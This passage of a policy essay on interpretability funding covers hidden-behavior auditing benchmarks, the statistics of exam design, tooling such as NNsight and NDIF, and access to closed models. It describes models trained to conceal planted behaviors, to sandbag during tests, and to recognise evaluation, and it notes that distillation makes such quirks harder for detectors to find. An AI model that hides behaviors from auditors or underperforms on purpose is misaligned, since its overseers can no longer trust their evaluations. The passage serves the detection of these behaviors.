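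Once a team knows the answer to this kind of game, it can't play again with a better tool. Anthropic later replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, and AuditBench also uses one.

Success rates on AuditBench varied widely between models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviors by training on documents that described them, and others by training on conversations that demonstrated them. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest combination.

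Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where the agent found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that only prompt the model.

*Pando* more carefully separates what prompting contributes from what internal tools add. Each of its 720 models makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule that depends on up to four of ten listed facts. The researchers trained some models to explain the rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent then saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave a false explanation or none, tools that measure how much each fact influences the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while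 sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

AuditBench has no innocent models, so an agent can't lose points by accusing one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared two models that concealed their abilities during tests and three honest ones that could have odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and applying probes to the activations. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one of the concealing models and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

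### An illustrative program

The following program is the author's own illustration, and no agency has proposed it. It answers the Heilmeier questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Aim | Say whether a model has a hidden behavior, what it is and when it appears |
| Present methods | AI agents that mostly question the model and often miss the behavior |
| What is new | Rival teams work on the same secret models, including clean ones, in repeated rounds |
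| Who cares | Agencies that buy AI models, and companies that check their own before release |
| Risks | Planted behaviors may differ from natural ones, and teams may learn the tester's habits |
| Cost | About $32 million: five teams at $1.5 million a year each, a test team at $2 million a year, and $3 million for computing |
| Time | Three years, in two phases of 18 months |
| Exams | At the end of each phase, identify the behavior in 80% of 100 unseen models and wrongly accuse no more than 5% of 100 clean ones |

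The models in the first exam would have new behaviors but familiar designs and training methods. In the second exam, the designs and training methods would be new too.

The scoring rules matter as much as the 80%. AuditBench lets the agent make ten guesses and counts a success if any is right. If a team learned the list of 14 behaviors, ten guesses would cover 71% of them without any investigation. The program should therefore accept only one description per model. It should also ask the team to predict how the model will respond to new prompts, as *Pando* does, so that a vague description such as "biased on political topics" earns little.

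The clean models need as much extra training as the others, on harmless data, and some should have harmless quirks. Otherwise a team could tell the two groups apart just by detecting which models somebody had modified.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high for a buyer. If 10 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, a tool that met both targets would catch 8 of them but also flag about 50 of the 990 clean models. Only about one in seven flagged models would have a fault. The tool would still be useful to a laboratory that can investigate every flagged model, but not to an agency that wants to reject models automatically.

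The tester should also run an agent that can only chat with the models, and publish its score beside the teams' scores. This agent would serve the same purpose as LAGR's baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current agent might do much better with chat alone. If it reached 80%, the agencies would have what they wanted, but the program would have no reason to keep paying for interpretability research. The tester should therefore update the agent before every round.

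### How many models does a fair exam need?

Suppose the first exam had only ten models with planted behaviors, and a team identified eight. The team would appear to have met the target, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 44% to 97%. If it identified 80 out of 100, the interval would be about 71% to 87%.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
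| 8 of 10 behaviors identified | 44–97% |
| 80 of 100 behaviors identified | 71–87% |
| 0 of 10 clean models accused | 0–31% |
| 5 of 100 clean models accused | 2–11% |

These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. For 8 of 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which a team would have a 2.5% chance of getting eight or more right, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting eight or fewer right.

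The difference matters at a go/no-go point because a manager may cancel a team's contract based on the result. On a 10-model exam, a team whose true rate of finding behaviors is 60% would have a 17% chance of scoring at least 8. With five such teams, there would be a 60% chance that at least one passed by luck. On a 100-model exam, the chance of such a team scoring at least 80 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

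Even on a larger exam, a team whose true rate is exactly 80% will score below 80 out of 100 more than two times in five, so the manager would often stop a team that had reached the target. A lower pass mark works better. At 70 out of 100, an 80% team passes about 99% of the time and a 60% team about 2.5%.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, and in AuditBench they aren't. Its 56 models consist of 14 behaviors in four versions each, and an agent that recognizes flattery in one version is more likely to recognize it in another. Statisticians adjust for this with:

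effective number = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ were 0.5, AuditBench's 56 models would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Running the agent 16 times on each model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, makes that model's score more precise but doesn't add behaviors. Ideally, each of the program's 100 models should have a different behavior.

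Exams of this size are feasible, since *Pando* has 720 models, though small ones. People couldn't investigate all the models themselves, however. Taylor and colleagues allowed 32 working hours per model in the first phase of their game, and at that rate 200 models would take each team more than three person-years. The teams would have to submit automated investigators, and people could check a sample of the results.

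### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

A model that has learned one odd behavior from a narrow set of examples may carry obvious traces of those examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a simple test on 33 models with planted behaviors. The researchers ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying details.

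If natural faults leave no such traces, a tool could score 80% in the program and find nothing in practice. The researchers found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, so the problem seemed easy to fix.

Mixing unrelated data into training doesn't reliably make planted quirks harder for activation oracles to detect. These oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested them, along with other tools, on small models in which they had planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' success in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

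Two other changes made the quirks much harder to find. One was mixing the quirk into the data for a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. The other was distillation, in which a clean model learns the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already has it. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. Distillation is also cheap, so a tester could include many distilled models.

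Planting a behavior can also make it artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting often damages the rest of the model. Some of *Pando*'s models, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that had kept more of their general knowledge revealed more about the planted behavior under the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as words.

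Wang and colleagues suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 0.7, the model keeps 70% of the change. A tester could lower q until the model's general abilities recovered, as long as the planted behavior survived.

A testbed model may not have the behavior it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its stated behavior on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. If nobody screens the models before an exam, a team can lose points for failing to find a behavior that a model barely shows.

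So a tester can answer much of the objection by using several training methods, including distillation, and by checking every model before the exam. A program could also report the 80% figure separately for each method, to show whether a tool works only on the easy ones. But nobody knows which method best imitates a natural fault, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether gains on planted behaviors carry over. That paper scores a tool by how much it helps an agent predict a model's behavior. A tester can check these predictions by running the model, so the program could add a prediction round on models with nothing planted in them.

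### Teams will study the examiner

Five teams with contracts at stake will learn whatever they can about the test, so organizers usually keep it secret. Mueller and colleagues publish practice data for their benchmark but keep a private test set, which for the Mary-and-John task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants uploaded their results and the organizers' system scored them on the private set.

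Keeping the test models secret wouldn't be enough. If one group builds them all in the same way, teams will gradually fit their tools to that group's methods, even without seeing a single test model. When Szablewski and colleagues changed only the source of the training data for one quirk, mentioning submarines in discussions of the military, the new models were consistently harder for the interpretability tools they tested to interpret. The program could pay two or three separate groups to build models, and add a new training method in each round.

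The tester must also be independent of the teams. Taylor and colleagues had a referee who enforced the rules and judged the evidence. To win, the investigators had to put the probability that a model was hiding its abilities at 90% or more for every model that was, and at 50% or less for every honest one. They also had to present evidence that the referee could follow. A program could have NIST do the testing, as TrojAI did.

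TrojAI could keep its detectors offline, but many of today's investigators are agents that rely on commercial models accessed over the internet. Their queries about a test model pass through the servers of a company that might be working with one of the teams. The tester could require investigators to use an open-weight model, which would make them somewhat less capable, or retire each test model after one test.

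Changing the exam makes it harder to measure progress. If scores rise from 60% to 75%, the tools may have improved or the new models may be easier. School examiners face the same problem and often repeat a few secret questions from year to year. The program could similarly reuse about 20 of its models, as long as it never told the teams which ones. As a second check, the tester could also run the old version of the chat-only agent in each new round.

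Teams might also depend on help that a real buyer wouldn't have. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the strongest results generally came from comparing a model with the original it was made from, which a buyer may not have. The second exam should therefore withhold the original for at least half of the models.

### What would a program add?

Small groups already build good testbeds. *The Model Organism Lottery* came out of a winter research program in London, with extra grant support, and AuditBench came largely from Anthropic's fellowship program. A funder that only wants another collection of models can fund one for a small fraction of $32 million.

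It is harder to get people to use a testbed in a way that allows a fair comparison. The 2025 competition was open to anyone but attracted only four teams. Some of them improved on the best earlier methods, but Arad and colleagues acknowledge that there were few submissions. An ARPA-style program can pay several strong groups to test their methods on the same tasks, pay someone else to design those tasks, and move money toward the methods that work. Grants to individual laboratories don't normally do this.

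The arrangement would also be useful even if every team failed, because the tester could publish most of the models with their answers after each round, withholding only those it planned to reuse. Two exams would produce up to 400 models, half of them clean, each with a record of how five competing methods performed on it.

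## Who should build and maintain interpretability tooling and access to large models?

Researchers can't study a published test model unless they can load it and examine its internals. Small models run on a single GPU, and free software for studying them has existed for years. The largest open-weight models need many GPUs and engineers to keep everything working, so someone has to pay for hosting for as long as researchers want to use them.

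### One experiment from start to finish

*NNsight and NDIF* includes a short experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using the prompt "The truth is the". In one layer about halfway through the model, the researchers set three of the 14,336 neurons to 10, and the model finished the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

To repeat this, a researcher first loads the model's 8 billion parameters into memory and runs the prompt. The model's ordinary code discards its activations as it goes. The researcher therefore adds hooks, small pieces of code that run at a chosen point inside the model. One hook can save the three neurons' values and another can overwrite them. The researcher then compares the scores that the model gives to possible next words:

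effect = (score of "lie" − score of "truth") with the edit − the same difference without it

A large effect suggests that the neurons matter, but a careful researcher would also edit three random neurons to check whether that has a similar effect. Finally, the researcher would share the code and the result so that others can try to disprove the finding.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, makes the hooks easier to write. It converts many language models to one standard layout, so a hook for one model usually works on another. The conversion slows loading. In the NNsight team's tests, TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the Llama model and NNsight took 6, but both then ran a standard editing experiment in about a third of a second. NNsight leaves the model's own code in place and works with any network written in PyTorch, the most widely used software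 for neural networks, while TransformerLens handles only transformer language models.

Neither library shows the researcher which three neurons to edit. Circuit-tracing tools help with that by drawing a graph of the features that contributed to an answer, with arrows showing how strongly each influenced the next. Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracer originally worked on only a few models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that uses NNsight to run it on almost any language model, if someone writes a short file matching the names of the model's parts. Another group, OpenMOSS, has since extended the graphs to attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another.

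Neuronpedia lets researchers upload graphs to share and checks the files for errors. It also displays graphs that Anthropic made for Claude Haiku 3.5. Outsiders can examine these graphs but can't generate graphs for new prompts, because the model is closed.

Neuronpedia used NNsight for several models in January 2026. By the end of August it had written its own engine for all its production work, which Lin announced in *Introducing* (2026). The engine offers 34 standard places to read or change activations, and in one demonstration on a large DeepSeek model it generated text about seven times as fast as the usual library. Having two overlapping tools has already been useful, even if it looks wasteful. Lin's team compared the new engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and found several errors in the others. A hook in slightly the wrong place still returns plausible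 numbers, so a researcher with only one tool might never notice the mistake.

### How NDIF shares one model among many researchers

The 8-billion-parameter experiment fits on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, from the same family, is far too large for that, and this size limit has shaped what researchers study. The NNsight team surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that TrojAI also used, on which random guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were available, but few laboratories could run them.

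The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau's team runs at Northeastern University, lets researchers send experiments to a large hosted model from their own laptops. With NNsight, they can test code on a small model locally, then add "remote=True" to run it on a large one.

NNsight turns the experiment's code into an intervention graph instead of executing it straight away. The graph lists the operations and the places where they connect to the model. For the Llama example, it would contain the instruction to set three neurons to 10, the point at which to do it, and a request to save the final scores. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. NDIF has already loaded the model in slices spread over several chips, and each slice receives the whole graph and carries out its part. NDIF then sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

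Researchers can share a copy of the model because the graph changes only one run and leaves the parameters alone, so other experiments on that copy are unaffected. Anthropic's private system, Garçon, lets its staff run any code inside a hosted model. This is more flexible but makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

NDIF also sends less data over the network than Petals, an older public service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. To edit an activation, a Petals user has to download it, change it and send it back. NDIF makes the edit on its own machines and can also calculate the effect there, so it can return a single number. It was much faster than Petals at experiments with edits, but about equally fast at running a model without them. NDIF was slower than running NNsight on one's own chip for very small models, because of the network delay, but faster for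 models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

### What does it cost to host a 405-billion-parameter model?

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. A common type of chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 11 chips. Rented machines usually have eight chips each and the software splits the model evenly, so a host would use two of them, or 16 chips. The spare memory is needed to store the activations of everyone using the model.

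Rental prices vary a lot. At $3 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier to estimate the cost of training dictionaries, the bill would be:

| Setup | Per hour | Per year, running constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 11 chips, the bare minimum | $33 | $289,000 |
| 16 chips, a practical setup | $48 | $420,000 |
| 8 chips, storing one byte per parameter | $24 | $210,000 |

For the 16-chip setup, each extra dollar in the hourly price per chip adds about $140,000 a year. Storing each parameter in one byte is cheaper, but the rounding slightly alters the activations researchers want to measure.

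Suppose 100 researchers each wanted the model for 1,000 hours a year. If each rented 16 chips, they would pay $48,000 apiece, or $4.8 million in total. Sharing one copy would cost them $4,200 each. But on average more than 11 of them would be using it at any moment, so sharing works only if they spend most of their time writing code and reading results rather than running the model. That is probably true of most interpretability experiments, which often last less than a second, but not of training a dictionary, which can occupy a model for days.

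Engineers cost at least as much as chips. Two people at $250,000 a year each would cost more than the 16-chip setup, and a public service with only two engineers would be fragile.

### NDIF's grant and what it has bought

In 2024, NSF announced a four-year, $9 million grant for NDIF, or about $2.25 million a year. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF is committing the money in installments, with $1.6 million at the start and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025. The work includes hosting, software and a training program with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

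NSF planned for NDIF to run on DeltaAI, a publicly funded cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, the cluster would triple the center's AI capacity. Using DeltaAI spares NDIF from paying commercial rent, so the $9 million understates what the service costs the public.

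NDIF's hardware is modest. *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 chips and six older machines with four A40 chips each, all in Delta, another system at NCSA. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough for either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and takes about 670 gigabytes in its compact original format, but not for both at once. This is probably why NDIF labels its 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models "hot" and the two larger models "warm", and offers to load models on demand. A researcher who wants one of the larger models may have to wait for it.

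NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used either its hosting service or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online chat group. These are good numbers for a young academic project, but the paper count includes work by people who ran NNsight on their own chips. NSF would learn more from the number of papers that studied models too big for the researchers' own labs to run, since the hosting service is meant to provide access to those models.

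Access is free. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that anyone in the world can use the software, but the NSF-funded chips are for people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A website, Workbench, also lets people run experiments without writing code.

The grant ends on April 30, 2028, a few months before the Lean FRO's planned five years are up. NDIF doesn't appear to have published a plan for what happens after that. NNsight and the server software are open source, so they would remain available, and another university could set up its own copy of the service. But the free chips and the staff who maintain them would need new funding.

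### Who supplies the tools now?

NDIF is one of several suppliers, and they depend on very different kinds of funding.

| Supplier | What it provides | Funding | What it restricts or keeps private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | NNsight and NDIF | $9 million from NSF, plus public computing | Hosted chips, for people without US ties |
| Decode Research | Neuronpedia and SAELens | Donations | Very little, since code and data are open |
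| EleutherAI | Open models for research, such as Pythia, with snapshots from throughout training | Grants and donations | Very little |
| Transluce | Docent, a tool for analyzing AI agents' behavior, and outside audits | Includes contracts with AI companies and governments | Confidential material from audits |
| Goodfire | Some open dictionaries and a commercial platform | $50 million in one 2025 round, then more in 2026 | Its main product, for anyone without approved access |
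| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Circuit-tracer, Gemma Scope and other releases | Company budgets | The weights of Claude and Gemini, and internal tools |

Tooling as a whole is not neglected, although the case for a new organization depends on the claim that researchers and funders neglect it. Goodfire raised more than five times NDIF's whole grant in a single 2025 funding round. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors.

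Goodfire also shows that investors' money tends to produce tools for companies. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a service that let outside researchers find and adjust features in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Goodfire presented Ember as a way to open large-scale interpretability to the wider community, and released the dictionaries behind it, as promised. Its current product, Silico, helps companies understand and debug their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites customers to request access, and the title of Labenz's interview *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 a month. That price is reasonable for a company with a model to fix but too high for most graduate students.

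Some of Goodfire's best engineering stays in-house. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They modified SGLang, a program for serving large models. SGLang runs quickly by merging many users' requests and splitting long ones, so the activations came out jumbled, and a second program had to sort them back into the original documents while the model kept running.

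The system processed 14,000 tokens a second on one eight-chip machine. Ten machines could process 3 billion tokens in six hours and produce 33 terabytes of activations from one layer. This would use 480 chip-hours, which cost about $1,440 at $3 each, though the newest chips cost more. A simpler method would have taken about a week on the same hardware. So even a university could afford the computing once the software exists. Goodfire published the design but not an installable package. Building a public version would be a sensible, finite project for a small team.

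The free tools are maintained with far fewer resources. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, Neuronpedia was supposed to display its features. By late January, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading labels and pages for some of the models, and expected to finish in mid-February. Google is one of the world's richest companies, but a small nonprofit was doing the work to make its enormous set of dictionaries usable. Lin had warned in 2025 that Neuronpedia's collaborations were "bottlenecked on our engineering resources".

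The same few people have also contributed to several of these tools. Joseph Bloom worked on TransformerLens and later persuaded Lin to build Neuronpedia for researchers rather than as a game in which players labeled neurons. David Chanin develops SAELens, helped update circuit-tracer, and audited SAEBench. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, a lead developer of NNsight, worked on the same circuit-tracer update. If two or three of them took jobs at AI companies, several tools would suffer at once.

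Neuronpedia, however, is still active. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists seven updates between January and October 2026, including new collaborations with Anthropic. Companies, universities and volunteers build new tools quickly, but few funders pay for routine repairs, free hosting of very large models, or checks that different tools give the same answer. This neglect is narrower than advocates of a new organization might hope. A funder could cover much of the missing work by paying for a few more engineers at NDIF and Decode Research, which already have the users.

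### Can a temporary organization run a permanent service?

Some tooling projects can be finished. A team could build the public version of Goodfire's recording system, write a common test suite for all the engines, or get NDIF's software running at five more computing centers. An FRO or an ARPA-style program could fund any of these.

A service never reaches that point. Any new model design can break the hooks, chips eventually become obsolete, and users keep asking for help. A temporary organization can still start a service if it arranges the handover early.

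AI may make upkeep cheaper. Lin's team wrote its new engine with AI assistance and expects most people to use it through AI agents. Coding agents can probably do much of the work of supporting a new model. Someone still has to pay for chips and to decide whether the output is right, which is why the comparisons between engines matter.

The Lean FRO has considered a foundation as its exit. Suppose a combined service needed five engineers at $250,000 each and one model running on 16 chips, for about $1.67 million a year. A foundation that spent 4% of its endowment annually would need about $42 million to sustain the service. That is close to the entire budget of a large FRO, so a donor would have to give roughly as much to maintain the tools as to build them. The alternative is to raise the money each year, as Decode Research does now. Neuronpedia's *Decode* invites donations through Ashgro,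 a charity that hosts the project. This approach is flexible, but the staff have to keep fundraising.

A public facility looks like a better home for the hosting. NDIF already uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led program that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* promises to turn the pilot into a "durable public asset", which is what NDIF needs. NAIRR also has 28 private-sector contributors, some of which might provide chips.

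Computing centers normally lend a block of chips to one project for a limited time, but NDIF has to keep a model loaded for anyone who wants to use it. A facility may also pay for hardware more readily than for the programmers who answer questions and fix bugs. NSF could solve both problems by treating NDIF as a permanent part of NAIRR with its own staff budget. NSF would need to decide well before April 2028, because engineers will start looking for other jobs long before their salaries run out.

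The third exit, a company, brings in the most money but offers the least certainty. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. An acquisition could apply excellent tools to very important models, but it could also leave everyone else, including OpenAI's competitors, without a supplier.

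Open licenses limit that risk for software. Neuronpedia's code and data are under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and change them, so a buyer couldn't take back what is already public. But no license can oblige a company to keep a free server running. The safest arrangement is therefore for a public facility to pay for the chips and several funders to support the software, so that one can continue if the other fails.

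### Outsiders still can't open the most important models

Everything above works on open-weight models. NDIF has no access to the internals of GPT or Claude, and more funding wouldn't change that. An ARPA-style program, an FRO or a university wouldn't have access either. They can all develop methods on Llama, Kimi or DeepSeek models and hope the methods work on the models most people use, but only the companies that build those models can check whether they do.

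*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company host its model inside a secure system like NDIF while keeping the parameters and training methods secret. Outsiders would send in experiments to run next to the model and receive the results. The company could watch what they did and limit how much they downloaded.

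A tight download limit can still allow ordinary research. Goodfire's recording of Kimi's activations took up 11 kilobytes per token for one layer. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, a researcher could download the activations for about 900,000 tokens, which is plenty for studying a few thousand prompts but only 0.03% of what Goodfire collected. Anyone who wanted to train a dictionary would have to do it inside the system, where the company could see it.

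The proposal calls for the US government to provide lasting funding for NDIF and similar projects, a NIST working group to write technical standards for this kind of access, and computing power reserved for interpretability research. Its authors would benefit from all three. Bau directs NDIF, Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs a research group at MIT. It also predicts that companies that explain AI will come to dominate the industry, just as Google overtook the internet provider AOL. This prediction is speculative, but the technical proposal doesn't depend on it.

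One of their complaints has become less serious. In March 2025, outsiders who wanted to study the internals of a reasoning model worked mainly on DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI revealed nothing about the internals of its own models. OpenAI still keeps its strongest models closed, but it has since released the gpt-oss models with open weights, and Neuronpedia hosts one of them.

Motivating companies is the harder problem, because a standard would make access safer to grant but give them little reason to grant it. A company would have to set aside chips, accept some risk that activations reveal trade secrets, and expect embarrassing discoveries. *NNsight and NDIF* also warns that people could use such tools to find and exploit a model's weaknesses. No major developer of closed models appears to have adopted the proposal.

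In November 2026 OpenAI instead began letting a few outside groups work in a secure environment on its premises, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, two of which are connected to Bau's co-authors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Checking the quality of these tests is valuable, but it is different from running new experiments on the models' activations.

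OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

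Even a generous version of this would serve only a handful of trusted groups. A doctoral student with an unusual idea still couldn't try it on a closed model, but could try it on Llama through NDIF the same day. A funder without government power can do little about that except negotiate. An agency that buys AI could do more by writing contracts that require access to the models' internals for outside researchers. AI Forge's published rules don't guarantee that access.

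Open weights usually come without the training data, so a researcher may find an unwanted feature and have no way to learn where it came from. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data and methods as well as their weights, describes how Goodfire used these materials to trace unwanted behavior to a late stage of training. For questions about how a behavior arises, a smaller model with its full training record may be more useful than access to a much larger one.

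## Is interpretability ready for fixed milestones and multi-year plans?

Funding an ARPA-style program or an FRO means committing money for years to a stated goal. Skeptics object to doing this in interpretability because researchers don't agree on what success would look like, and because AI is changing so fast that a tool may be obsolete before its builders finish it. The usual response to such disagreement is to wait for the field to settle, but waiting has a serious drawback when the models keep changing.

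### The case that the field is too young

The argument has four steps:

1. A milestone works only if people agree in advance what result would count as success.
2. Interpretability researchers don't agree on that.
3. A funder who sets milestones anyway has to pick a definition, and the teams it pays will work to satisfy it.
4. If the definition is wrong, the funder will have spent years of scarce talent on the wrong work.

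There is good evidence that researchers disagree. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate.

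They also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. Eight had either not tested whether their explanations were true to the model or had assumed they were. Twenty-six of the 34 said the methods had helped them at least moderately, but that doesn't mean much if so many couldn't check the explanations.

People who work on interpretability share the critics' uncertainty. Sharkey wrote the review of open problems with researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Martian, an interpretability company, takes seriously the complaint that researchers have no agreed account of what a mechanism, a feature or a satisfactory explanation is. It also warns that much recent work tries to untangle overlapping features, when the overlap may not be the main obstacle to understanding models.

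A program designed in 2023 might well have locked in targets for dictionaries, and two years later Google DeepMind gave basic research on them a lower priority. The field is also small. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking models apart to see how they function. An FRO with 10 to 30 employees would equal 5% to 30% of that workforce, although it would probably hire many of its engineers from outside the field.

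Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can reduce a large model to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp, much as nobody forecasts the weather by tracking single molecules. If they are right, time won't solve the field's problem, and a funder who waits for agreement will never see it. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity across a network instead. Hendrycks helped develop one such method, so he has a stake in the recommendation, but the doubt about mechanisms doesn't depend on it.

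The argument's weakest assumption is that a milestone needs an agreed definition of the goal. LAGR's teams had to accept DARPA's way of timing the robots, but they never had to agree on how a robot should understand a landscape. A funder needs agreement on a test, which is much easier to get than agreement on a theory. Lock-in also depends on how rigid the contract is, and the FROs that Convergent supports already revise their near-term goals several times a year.

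### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried to work without an agreed theory. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now picks problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI turns out well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for problems researchers expect to matter with later ones.

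The team starts each task with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a linear probe. According to Nanda and colleagues, researchers should design a new method only after these fail. This order helps prevent researchers from repeating the early enthusiasm for dictionary learning.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had run safety tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognized that it was being tested, so its good behavior was weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activation patterns associated with this recognition and checked whether the model's behavior changed. They could do this without a complete theory of the model, and the result was relevant to a real decision about whether to trust it.

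Practical tasks also answer part of the objection from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who reject the argument that methods might come before theory in interpretability, as they did in deep learning. They say deep learning had a clear signal of progress because its predictions kept getting better, while explainability has no such signal. A proxy task supplies one, at least for that task. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves want researchers to test whether explanations help with specific jobs such as debugging and auditing. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and exempt research that only tries to understand how models work.

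Practical tasks have drawbacks, though. The Google team believes its new approach has already proved more promising than the old one, but it is judging its own work. If most researchers follow, few will be left to find out whether a model can be fully understood. A proxy task can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. For example, a method that detects lies in current models may fail on later ones that represent the truth differently, and nobody can check this until those models exist.

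A funder who doesn't want to bet on a theory can pay for benchmarks and tests that stay useful whichever method succeeds. Martian asks for benchmarks that compare interpretability methods with linear probes, prompting and extra training. It calls comparing the methods only with one another "grading on a curve". It also asks for regression tests. For example, if a researcher edits a model to stop it from writing insecure code, a regression test checks that the model can still write the code it wrote correctly before.

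One of Anthropic's goals shows how much the wording of a milestone matters. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have, so nobody can tell when a tool detects most of them.

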